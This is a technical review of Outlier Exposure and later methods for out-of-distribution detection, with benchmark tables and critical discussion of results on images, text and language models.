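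Here FPR95 is the share of ID examples that the detector wrongly flags as OOD. Random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95% and an AUPR of about 17%.

### Average results for image classifiers

The table compares the MSP detector before and after fine-tuning with OE, averaged over all test outliers for each ID dataset.

| ID dataset | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% → 100.0% | 6.3% → 0.1% | 91.1% → 99.9% |
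| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 97.8% | 34.9% → 9.5% | 59.2% → 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 87.9% | 62.7% → 38.5% | 30.1% → 58.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% → 92.2% | 66.3% → 14.0% | 27.2% → 79.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% → 90.6% | 63.5% → 28.2% | 33.1% → 71.0% |

These were very large improvements in 2018, especially for five or ten epochs of fine-tuning. When set to catch 95% of outliers, the ordinary Tiny ImageNet classifier wrongly flagged two out of three familiar images. After OE, it wrongly flagged one in seven. The house-number classifier had little room to improve, but its result shows that auxiliary and test outliers don't have to look alike. Its auxiliary outliers were everyday photographs, while its test outliers included emoji-like icons and printed characters.

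### Failures that the averages hide

The averages give every test dataset equal weight, however easy it is. Three of the eight test datasets for the CIFAR classifiers were artificial: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (in which every pixel value is randomly one of two extremes) and computer-generated blobs. The FPR95 for each dataset shows how much these three affect the averages.

| Test outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
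|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4% → 0.7% | 54.3% → 12.1% |
| Rademacher noise | 47.6% → 0.5% | 39.0% → 17.1% |
| Blobs | 16.2% → 0.6% | 58.0% → 12.1% |
| Textures | 42.8% → 12.2% | 71.5% → 54.4% |
| House numbers | 28.8% → 4.8% | 69.3% → 42.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 47.5% → 17.3% | 70.4% → 49.8% |
| LSUN scenes | 38.7% → 12.1% | 74.0% → 57.5% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5% → 28.0% | 64.9% → 62.1% |

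For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the average error on the three artificial datasets fell from 50.4% to 13.8%. On the five datasets of photographs it fell only from 70.0% to 53.3%, and on CIFAR-10 images, the outliers most similar to the training data, it barely changed. The overall average of 38.5% is therefore of little use to a developer who expects photographs of unfamiliar objects.

The scene classifier had a similar problem. Its average error fell by more than half, but its error on photographs from 69 scene categories outside Places365 rose from 87.3% to 87.5%, close to the rate expected from guessing. The density-ratio interpretation of OE offers a likely explanation. The auxiliary outliers came from ImageNet-22K, which is mostly pictures of objects. A photograph of an unfamiliar kind of room or landscape resembles the training scenes much more than it resembles those objects, so even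 an ideal OE network would show little uncertainty about it.

OE worked well on some near outliers. On images from ImageNet classes that Tiny ImageNet leaves out, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's error fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. The auxiliary outliers were other classes from the same larger collection, which probably made the task easier. The same classifier did poorly on noise. Its error fell to 0.4% or less on house numbers and both scene datasets, but only from 72.6% to 45.4% on Gaussian noise and from 51.7% to 49.0% on Rademacher noise. Noise lies far from both the ID images and the auxiliary outliers, and the OE loss does not constrain the network there.

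More recent experiments also show that OE's benefit depends heavily on the ID dataset. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) reran OE with other auxiliary outliers. They treat ID data as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector misses. With Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary outliers, OE reduced this share from 52.2% to 13.8% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. For a classifier of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a version of ImageNet-21K as outliers, the share fell only from 75.2% to 61.9%.

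Even the ImageNet improvement may not come entirely from the outliers. Fine-tuning also raised classification accuracy from 68.7% to 75.9%, which suggests that the original network could still benefit from ordinary training. On this larger problem, a post-hoc detector that needed no retraining beat plain OE with the MSP. The detector measures how well the main patterns in ID features can reconstruct an input's features, and it missed 48.6% of outliers on the original network.

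### Text classifiers and models without classes

OE worked well on text. The ID datasets were 20 Newsgroups (posts sorted by topic), TREC (questions sorted into 50 types) and SST (film reviews labeled positive or negative). The test outliers included image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and blog posts. Using Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary outliers raised average AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7% on 20 Newsgroups, from 82.1% to 99.3% on TREC and from 61.6% to 89.3% on SST.

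The paper's appendix gives an average AUROC of 90.1% for SST, which differs slightly from the figure in the main text. The individual results in the appendix average to the main text's figure, and 90.1% matches a separate experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia sentences with books from Project Gutenberg, so the appendix average is probably a copying error. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

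Outlier Exposure improved PixelCNN++ most on house numbers, to which this density model had assigned higher probability than to its own CIFAR-10 training images. Its AUROC on house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, so it went from usually ranking the two groups in the wrong order to usually ranking them correctly. It still wasn't a usable detector of house numbers, because catching 95% of them meant wrongly flagging 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over all test outliers, AUROC rose from 65.8% to 83.7%.

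For language models trained on the Penn Treebank, the test outliers came from the English Web Treebank, a collection of online writing. OE raised average AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2% for the word model and from 77.5% to 86.3% for the character model. It also lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 38.7% to 20.8% for classifiers with a confidence branch.

### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Most of these results come from fine-tuned networks. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with OE from the start, both detection and classification improved.

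| CIFAR-10 network | FPR95 | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.9% | 5.16% |
| Fine-tuned with OE | 9.50% | 5.27% |
| Trained with OE from scratch | 6.15% | 4.26% |

Fine-tuning a network with Outlier Exposure barely reduced its accuracy, and a network trained with it from scratch made about a sixth fewer errors than the ordinary network. The outliers may have acted as additional training images and helped the network learn better features.

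Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, got the opposite result for accuracy. They trained a different type of network, a ResNet-18, from scratch on CIFAR-10, with TIN-597 as the outlier dataset. OE significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It reduced accuracy by more than 10% on photographs of the same classes from other sources and CIFAR-10 images degraded by blur, noise, fog and similar effects.

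These images have undergone covariate shift, so each still has a correct label among the ten classes. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of inputs. Lower confidence alone would not reduce accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks first. OE must therefore also have changed the top-ranked class for some of the images, perhaps by weakening features that they share with the outliers.

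The two experiments used different networks and auxiliary outliers, so they don't settle how OE generally affects accuracy. They show that a developer should measure accuracy on shifted images as well as on the standard test set. For example, a network that becomes unsure about every scan from a hospital's new machine may look like a good outlier detector but be less useful.

### What makes auxiliary outliers useful

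Real images worked much better than generated ones as training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the GAN method of Lee and colleagues with its default settings and tested one network on all outliers, instead of tuning a new one for each kind. On CIFAR-10, training with the GAN raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and FPR95 worsened from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with OE then brought AUROC to 97.2% and FPR95 to 11.8%.

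The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GAN, because its default settings may not have suited these tests. But a developer who doesn't know the future outliers can't tune the GAN on them, so the results with default settings are closer to real use than the original results were.

In-distribution images with added noise worked even worse as auxiliary outliers. The classifier quickly learned to recognize the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of outliers. Noise is still useful for choosing a setting, as work on ReAct and the Laplace approximation showed, because a search over a few candidate values can't memorize a pattern the way a network with millions of weights can.

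The variety of the auxiliary images mattered more than their number. Using only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images made detection negligibly worse. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but using them as auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped, probably because ten classes cover too little of what the classifier might encounter.

A more direct test used CIFAR-10 as ID data and varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes that served as auxiliary outliers:

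| Outlier classes | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% |
| 30 | 85.1% |
| 50 | 85.3% |

Adding the remaining classes barely helped. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that variety matters more than size, but the test does not fully separate the two. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so going from 10 to 30 classes also increases the number of images from 5,000 to 15,000. A cleaner test would hold the number of images constant. The results also come from only one pair of datasets, which have a similar visual style, so they do not show that 30 classes are enough in general.

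### How close the outliers should be to the ID data

Auxiliary outliers that differ from the ID data in some obvious way give the network an easy cue. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the Wikipedia text to look more like the ID text.

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) supports the same idea for images. In one experiment, two CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained separately with each of three sets of auxiliary outliers: house numbers, CIFAR-10 images, and images generated to be close to CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which none of the classifiers had trained on, the generated outliers helped most and house numbers least. So generated outliers can work well when they are close enough to the ID data, despite the poor results with the earlier GAN.

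Hendrycks and colleagues also gave more weight to the auxiliary outliers that were hardest for the network to detect. This improved detection of the hardest test outliers, however, it made detection of noise and other unnatural images slightly worse. From images near the ID data, the network learns small differences in content but gets little information about inputs with no recognizable content.

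Auxiliary outliers that are very different from the ID data can still improve detection when the ID data is simple. In preliminary experiments with handwritten digits as the ID data, using everyday photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers raised AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. Li and colleagues found that OE did not help their CIFAR-10 classifier detect digits as outliers, though it improved detection on most of their other datasets. They suggest that digits differ too much from natural images for what the classifier learned from TIN-597 to apply.

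A useful collection of outliers would therefore include images close enough to the ID data that the network can't rely on trivial differences, and enough variety to cover inputs further away. Neither property guarantees success on a particular outlier, as the scene classifier's failure on unseen scenes shows.

### Calibration when outliers are present

A network that is perfectly calibrated on in-distribution data can still be badly calibrated in use, where some inputs may be outliers. Suppose it classifies 100 in-distribution images with 80% confidence and gets 80 of them right. If it also classifies 100 outliers with 80% confidence, it gets all of them wrong, because none of its classes is correct. Its accuracy across the 200 images is then 40%, half its confidence.

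Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on an equal mix of ID examples and outliers, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong. They used the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy and gives large gaps extra weight. With temperature scaling applied to the networks with and without OE, OE reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 19.4% to 9.3%.

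The size of this improvement depends on the proportion of inputs that are outliers. With one outlier per hundred inputs, the total error would depend mostly on calibration on ID data, and OE may even make it larger. When Kristiadi and colleagues measured calibration on ID data alone, their OE network had a larger error than their ordinary network on CIFAR-10. The RMS result is good evidence that OE reduces misplaced confidence on outliers, but a developer needs a rough idea of how common outliers will be to know whether OE will improve overall calibration.

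### Equal probabilities or an extra class

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found an extra class for outliers less competitive than equal probabilities, but later comparisons have mostly been more favorable.

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, trained networks with such an extra class on 100,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They used the probability of the extra class as the outlier score and compared the results with the published OE figures for the same architecture. The table gives FPR95 with outliers as the positive class.

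| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, OE | CIFAR-10, extra class | CIFAR-100, OE | CIFAR-100, extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| LSUN scenes | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Places365 scenes | 17.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The extra class did far better than OE on scenes and about equally well on noise. On house numbers with the CIFAR-100 classifier, the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 12 percentage points). The comparison left out the hardest case, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Thulasidasan and colleagues also did not retrain the OE networks themselves, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both methods in the same way, the methods performed about equally well.

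On text, the extra class outperformed OE in most comparisons but did much worse in some. With the film-review classifier, the extra class had an AUROC of 99.7% on restaurant reviews, compared with 92.7% for OE, but only 70.7% on short image descriptions, compared with 88.3% for OE.

An extra class may do badly when test outliers resemble the ID data more than they resemble the training outliers. Li and colleagues built a small example to show this, in which a classifier distinguished keyboards from porcupines and had an extra class of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. OE would have the same difficulty with so few kinds of outliers, so the example shows the risk of narrow training data as much as a weakness of the extra class.

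*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) raises the separate problem that a single outlier class may be too simple to represent many unrelated skin conditions. Its classifier instead has a separate output for each outlier condition available in training, and its loss also penalizes confusing an outlier condition with a familiar one. Unlike OE, this method requires labels for the outliers.

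### A practical test on apple leaves

Most of the evidence so far comes from standard collections of small images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested OE on photographs of apple leaves taken in orchards. The classifier sorts leaves into five categories: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. A tool like this could also receive photographs of other crops, flowers or objects that aren't plants, and it would be wrong to label any of them with an apple disease.

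The dataset had 15,675 images, of which 8,527 were used to fine-tune a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, surface textures and flowers, with flowers intended as the near outliers.

The table gives AUROC for each kind of outlier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the five classes, so rare diseases count as much as common ones.

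| Method | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MSP | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Independent yes-or-no output per class | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra outlier class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The ordinary network was no better than guessing at detection on cars and flowers. OE improved detection on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but it would still be hard to use as a filter for flowers, where its FPR95 was 84.7%. Energy fine-tuning, which trains the network to give outliers a low energy score, reduced this to 21.2%.

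Flowers were not consistently harder to distinguish from leaves than cars were, even though cars look nothing like leaves. Shah concludes that how similar images look to people is a poor guide to which ones a network will confuse. A developer who collects only outliers that look similar to the ID data may therefore miss others that the network would confuse with it.

The near-perfect result of the extra class does not show that an extra class is generally this much better than OE. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound because it assumes labeled outliers from the start, but OE used the same 1,600 images, also identified as outliers. Differences in training may matter more. The extra-class network started again from the ImageNet weights and used independent yes-or-no outputs, whereas OE fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a low learning rate. Independent outputs alone, without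 any outliers, raised AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. The task may also suit an extra class unusually well, since apple leaves are a narrow category and easy to tell apart from almost any other photograph.

The ordinary network's features already contained much of the information needed to detect the flower images. Scoring images by their distance to the five nearest training images in feature space gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers, almost as high as with OE, and required no outliers. The study reports the MSP's AUROC on flowers as 58% in this comparison, not 41.5%. Reversing the sign of the score would turn one figure into roughly the other, so the correct value is uncertain, but the distance score's AUROC is much higher than both.

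The study also found that training with OE from scratch, the approach that had worked best on CIFAR-10, did not converge stably with roughly 10,000 training images. A high learning rate combined with a large $\lambda$ made the network give nearly equal class probabilities to apple leaves as well as to outliers. Training became stable when Shah started from the finished classifier, lowered the learning rate and began with a period that emphasized classification. Fine-tuning therefore seems safer for a small specialized dataset, even if it gives up some of the improvement that a larger dataset would allow.

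## Later ways of choosing the outliers and changing the loss

The original Outlier Exposure method drew outliers at random from a large collection and trained the network to assign equal probability to every class for each outlier. Later methods select or create outliers more deliberately, or change what the network learns to do with them.

### After 80 Million Tiny Images

After 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn in 2020, many researchers switched to the cleaned set of 300,000 images. Its smaller size should matter little, since 50,000 images had worked almost as well in the original experiments.

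Other researchers switched to ImageNet. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet that overlap with neither the CIFAR classes nor the test outliers. When they discarded some of these images at random, they found that using more outliers did not always improve detection. They suggest that how informative the images are also matters. Several methods try to make the outliers more informative.

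### Selecting, mixing and altering outliers

A network quickly learns to give uncertain predictions for pictures that look nothing like its ID data, and training on more of them then helps little. ATOM, a 2021 method by Chen, Li and colleagues, therefore uses the current network in every epoch to score a large random pool of outliers. It trains mainly on those that score close to ID data, and also on adversarially altered versions of them. POEM (2022) also favors outliers near the boundary between ID and OOD data, but it draws one plausible boundary at random from a posterior distribution and keeps the outliers closest to that.

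MixOE creates new training images by blending an ID image with an outlier. In its simplest form it averages them pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{x} = a\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-a)\,x_{\text{out}}$$

The target is the same weighted average of the correct label and equal probabilities. With ten classes and $a = 0.7$, the correct class gets a target of $0.7 + 0.3/10 = 0.73$. This trains the network to lose confidence gradually between the two kinds of data. DivOE instead alters the outliers with adversarial perturbations, which extends the training set beyond the images the developer collected.

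Shen and colleagues compared these methods under similar conditions. The table shows the share of outliers missed (FPR95 with ID data as the positive class). The other papers on later methods discussed here also report this metric.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| POEM (selects outliers) | 17.8% | 67.8% |
| MixOE (blends them with ID images) | 13.6% | 70.1% |
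| DivOE (perturbs them) | 11.7% | 60.1% |

Only DivOE clearly beat plain OE on both datasets, though most of the CIFAR-10 figures come from the DivOE paper itself. DivOE's largest gain was on surface textures, where it reduced the share of images the CIFAR-10 classifier missed from 21.8% to 12.3%. MixOE helped on Places365 scenes (44.9% to 39.5%) but did slightly worse than plain OE on textures.

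MixOE did much worse when Wan and colleagues tested it, training a ResNet-18 from scratch instead of fine-tuning a Wide ResNet. Their MixOE network missed 51.5% of near outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 19.8% for OE. The published gains of such methods may therefore depend heavily on the network and the training schedule.

### Creating outliers in feature space

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) needs no outlier images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes VOS as estimating the feature distribution of each ID class and then sampling points from its low-probability regions. Like the Mahalanobis detector, VOS uses Gaussian distributions, but it uses them to generate training outliers.

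Such a point is a feature vector with no image behind it, so this method does not need to generate realistic pictures, as the early GAN method did. However, the quality of the outliers depends on the Gaussian model, and real features are not always Gaussian. A later method samples outliers without assuming a fixed form for the distribution. DREAM-OOD uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce photorealistic outliers.

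### How few outlier images are enough

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that a few hundred random images can be enough auxiliary outliers for a simpler task. In their main experiments, one class of a dataset is normal, and the detector must recognize images of all the other classes as anomalies. The network has no ID labels to predict, so it only has to separate normal images from the auxiliary outliers.

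They compared two ways of doing this. The first is an ordinary classifier with two classes, normal and outlier. The second, called hypersphere classification, maps each image to a vector $\phi(x)$ and uses the loss

$$\begin{cases} \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 & \text{for normal images} \\ -\log\big(1 - e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\big) & \text{for outliers} \end{cases}$$

The first line pulls normal images toward the origin, and the second pushes outliers away from it, strongly when they are close and hardly at all once they are far away. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 has a loss of 2.35, while one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of only 0.05. The normal images therefore end up in a compact region, whereas the ordinary classifier only learns a boundary between the two groups.

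With the full set of auxiliary outliers, the ordinary classifier reached an average AUROC of 97.7% on 30 ImageNet classes, slightly above the 97.3% of hypersphere classification. The best earlier method, which used no outliers, had reached 91.6%, and the ordinary classifier needed only about 256 random outliers to beat it. This is surprising because no collection of outliers covers everything abnormal, so one would expect the classifier to generalize badly. Hypersphere classification did better only with fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

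Liznerski and colleagues also trained detectors with a single outlier. Hypersphere classification reached an AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes with the best outlier they found for each class. On CIFAR-10, the best outliers gave 77.7% and the worst gave 43.3%, which is worse than random guessing. The best single outlier worked about as well as 32 random ones. The researchers found the best and worst outliers with an evolutionary search that measured AUROC on the test data. The results show how informative one image can be, but a developer without the test anomalies cannot find such an image this way.

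The worst outliers often had colors similar to those of the normal images. Earlier work had found near outliers especially useful. The two results may be compatible, since a thousand near outliers can show the network where the normal class ends, but a single one may teach it to reject something that normal images also contain.

A few outliers are enough when the normal data is a single, fairly uniform class. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, treating all classes except one as normal, the detectors needed more outliers to do well. Random photographs were also little help in finding defects in manufactured objects such as screws and bottles, because they contain little information about what such defects look like. Even with all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, hypersphere classification reached an AUROC of only about 70%, compared with about 99% for the best specialized method.

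Large pretrained models can make auxiliary outliers less important. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, measures how well an image matches a text. Liznerski and colleagues used it to compare each image with a caption such as "a photo of a cat" and with "a photo of something". Without any training on normal images or outliers, this gave an average AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning CLIP with outliers raised the average to 99.6%. On handwritten digits, it raised the AUROC from 59.0% to 96.0%. CLIP's training data may include pictures of the test anomalies, although its developers found that removing such overlaps barely changed its average performance on other tasks.

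### Detecting unfamiliar text with few examples

Suitable outliers can be much harder to find for text in a less common language, or for recordings of broken machines. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) developed a detector that can use anything from no auxiliary examples to many thousands. It works on a language model's token embeddings, the vectors that the model computes for each word or piece of a word, and leaves the model unchanged.

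Earlier detectors averaged all the embeddings of a text and measured the Mahalanobis distance from the average to the ID data. Averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose every ID text has two tokens with embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while every outlier has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so the detector cannot tell the texts apart.

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a text whose embeddings form the columns of a matrix $Z$, it computes

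$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(w_j^\top Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w_j) - c_j\big)^2$$

where each $w_j$ is a learned direction and $c_j$ is the corresponding value for the whole ID training set. The softmax gives more weight to tokens that point in the direction $w_j$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. In the example, the direction (1, 1) picks out the token near (1, 1) in an ID text and finds no such token in an outlier. At $\beta = 0$ all tokens count equally, and with as many directions as the embeddings have dimensions, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance of the average. When auxiliary outliers are available, the method trains with the hypersphere loss, using $d^2$ as the squared distance and a weight on the outlier term.

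The main test used a model that summarizes BBC news articles, with articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as the test outliers. Without training on auxiliary outliers, AP-OOD missed 4.7% of the test outliers on average, compared with 27.8% for the next best method. With 10,000 texts from a general web collection as auxiliary outliers, it missed 0.1%. On the Reddit posts and dialogues, most methods that can use auxiliary data were almost perfect after training on as few as eight auxiliary examples.

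Even for the version trained without outliers, Hofmann and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the shape of the detector by its AUROC on held-out auxiliary outliers. A developer with no outliers would have to choose these settings differently, and the choice matters. In a separate comparison, AP-OOD missed 5.9% of the outliers with $\beta = 0.5$ and 18.2% with $\beta = 2$.

Auxiliary data also had mixed effects on an English-to-French translation model. The table compares AP-OOD without training outliers and with 100,000 sentences from the web.

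| Test outliers | Missed without training outliers | Missed with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Film subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Medical text | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Legal text | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Average over eight datasets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

The average improved greatly, but detection of medical and legal text got worse at this threshold. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the auxiliary data shapes the boundary, so the boundary may be wrong for outliers that appear later. Web text may contain many sentences unlike a translation of the Koran and still be poor training data for detecting contracts as outliers.

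### The energy loss

OE's target of equal probabilities constrains only the differences between the logits. Outliers with logits (10, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0) both have the lowest possible outlier loss. The energy of an input, $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, also depends on the overall level of the logits. This is ReAct's energy score with the sign reversed, so familiar inputs should have low energy. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so the two outliers have energies of about −11.1 and −1.1.

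Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to separate the energies of the two groups by adding this term to the classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

The margins $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are hyperparameters, with $m_{\text{in}}$ lower than $m_{\text{out}}$. The loss penalizes ID images with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. If $m_{\text{out}}$ is −5, the outlier with logits (10, 10, 10) has a loss of $6.1^2 \approx 37$, and the one with logits (0, 0, 0) has none. Once an input's energy is on the right side of its margin, the loss no longer pushes it further, as with the margin loss for PixelCNN++.

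Energy fine-tuning did better than OE on apple leaves but worse in the comparison by Shen and colleagues. There, it reduced the share of outliers missed by the energy score from 32.8% to 18.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.4% to 66.9% on ImageNet, but OE missed fewer on both. Controlling the overall level of the logits is therefore not always an advantage. The loss also adds two margins that the developer has to choose, and suitable values depend on the size of the network's logits.

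### Softer targets for outliers

Wan and colleagues object to equal probabilities for a different reason. A school bus resembles a truck more than it resembles a cat, but OE trains a classifier with these two classes to treat both answers as equally likely. Their method, AOE, preserves some of the resemblance. It divides the network's own logits for the outlier by a temperature $T$ and uses the result as the target:

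$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

Suppose a network gives a school bus logits of 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat.

| | Truck | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probabilities | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| AOE target at $T = 2$ | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| OE target | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The gradient on the truck logit (current probability minus target) is 0.20 with AOE and 0.60 with OE, so AOE pulls the logits together about a third as strongly.

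The temperature $T$ is learned through two loss terms. One moves the softened target toward equal probabilities, and the other moves the network's output toward the softened target. In joint training, both terms update the temperature and the weights together. In alternating training, each step first updates the temperature, then holds it fixed while updating the weights. In the experiments, $T$ typically settled between 1.5 and 2, then declined near the end of training. AOE discards the temperature after training, so the detector runs as fast as one trained with OE.

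The theoretical case for AOE is weaker than its results. Wan and colleagues show correctly that a small training step toward equal probabilities shrinks the differences between logits. They then derive an upper limit on the separation $\Delta$, the average MSP of ID data minus that of outliers:

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - g - \frac{1}{2}g(1-g)\,\nu^2 + R, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-\mu_{\text{out}}}}$$

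Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ are the average gaps between the two highest logits for ID data and for outliers, $\nu^2$ is the variance of the gap for outliers, and $R$ collects the remaining terms. They interpret the formula as a trade-off in which shrinking the outliers' gap helps up to a point and then hurts.

The main terms do not support this interpretation. If $\mu_{\text{in}}$ stays the same, the limit is highest when the outliers' gap and its variance are both zero, which is what OE aims for. An upper limit also cannot show that the actual separation is smaller. If equal probabilities do harm, they more likely do so by affecting the ID images. The network uses the same features for trucks and school buses, so removing all evidence of "truck" from school buses may weaken that evidence in trucks.

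AOE's outlier loss, when it acts alone, also pushes the logits toward equality, as OE's does. At any fixed temperature above 1, its gradient with respect to the logits is zero only when they are all equal. AOE's gradient is weaker than OE's before the logits become equal, so the classification loss has more influence over images that resemble an ID class.

The table compares OE with AOE using joint training. The networks were ResNet-18s, and ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes.

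| ID dataset | Near outliers missed, OE → AOE | Far outliers missed, OE → AOE | ID accuracy, OE → AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% → 17.4% | 13.1% → 10.6% | 94.6% → 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% → 30.1% | 54.8% → 46.1% | 76.8% → 76.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% → 50.8% | 35.2% → 33.1% | 85.8% → 86.5% |

The improvements are consistent but mostly small. The one large improvement, for far outliers on CIFAR-100, depended strongly on the network. With a Wide ResNet, plain OE missed only 36.3% of these outliers, and AOE missed 35.0%.

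A control experiment suggests that much of the large gain did not come from preserving resemblances. When Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels, the CIFAR-100 network missed 50.2% of far outliers, about halfway between OE and AOE. Random labels contain no information about which class an outlier resembles, so they may have helped by pushing the network less strongly toward equal probabilities. On CIFAR-10, however, the network detected far outliers slightly worse with random soft labels than with OE, and better with AOE than with OE.

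AOE also helped when Wan and colleagues added it to MixOE and to two other methods that create outliers. They acknowledge that its advantage depends on auxiliary outliers that share something with the ID classes. A picture of an apron shares little with them, so its softened target is close to equal probabilities and AOE does almost the same as OE.

### Learning a subspace for each group

RecOE, Shen and colleagues' method, trains on the features instead of the class probabilities. It assumes that the features of ID images vary mainly within a subspace (a limited set of directions), and that the features of outliers vary within a different one. RecOE learns one subspace for ID data and one for auxiliary outliers while it fine-tunes the network.

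It first rescales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts the average of the group. For the resulting vector $\hat{z}_j$, the reconstruction error in subspace $j$ is

$$E_j(x) = \big\lVert \hat{z}_j - U_jU_j^\top\hat{z}_j\big\rVert^2$$

where the columns of $U_j$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The product $U_jU_j^\top\hat{z}_j$ is the part of the vector that lies in the subspace, and the error is the squared length of the rest. If the subspace is a horizontal line, for example, the vector (0.6, 0.8) keeps its horizontal part and has an error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

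The method adds three terms to the classification loss:

- **Fit:** low errors for ID images in the ID subspace and for outliers in the outlier subspace
- **Separation:** a penalty when an image's error in the other group's subspace is below a margin
- **Overlap:** a small penalty for directions that the two subspaces share

The detection score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the ID subspace, so a high score means the ID subspace describes the image better. Training starts with half of the directions and adds the rest in stages.

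RecOE missed 4.4% of outliers on CIFAR-10, where OE missed 13.8%, and 36.3% on ImageNet, where OE missed 61.9%. An epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took about 18% longer. On ImageNet, RecOE also beat the post-hoc detector that had outperformed plain OE.

The separation term mattered most. On CIFAR-10, RecOE missed 29.2% of outliers without it, 14.9% without the fit term and 4.8% without the overlap term. The second subspace contributed less than the design suggests. On ImageNet, a version trained and tested with only the ID subspace missed 38.2% of outliers, less than two percentage points more than the full method. The largest part of the improvement therefore seems to come from making ID features compact and easy to reconstruct.

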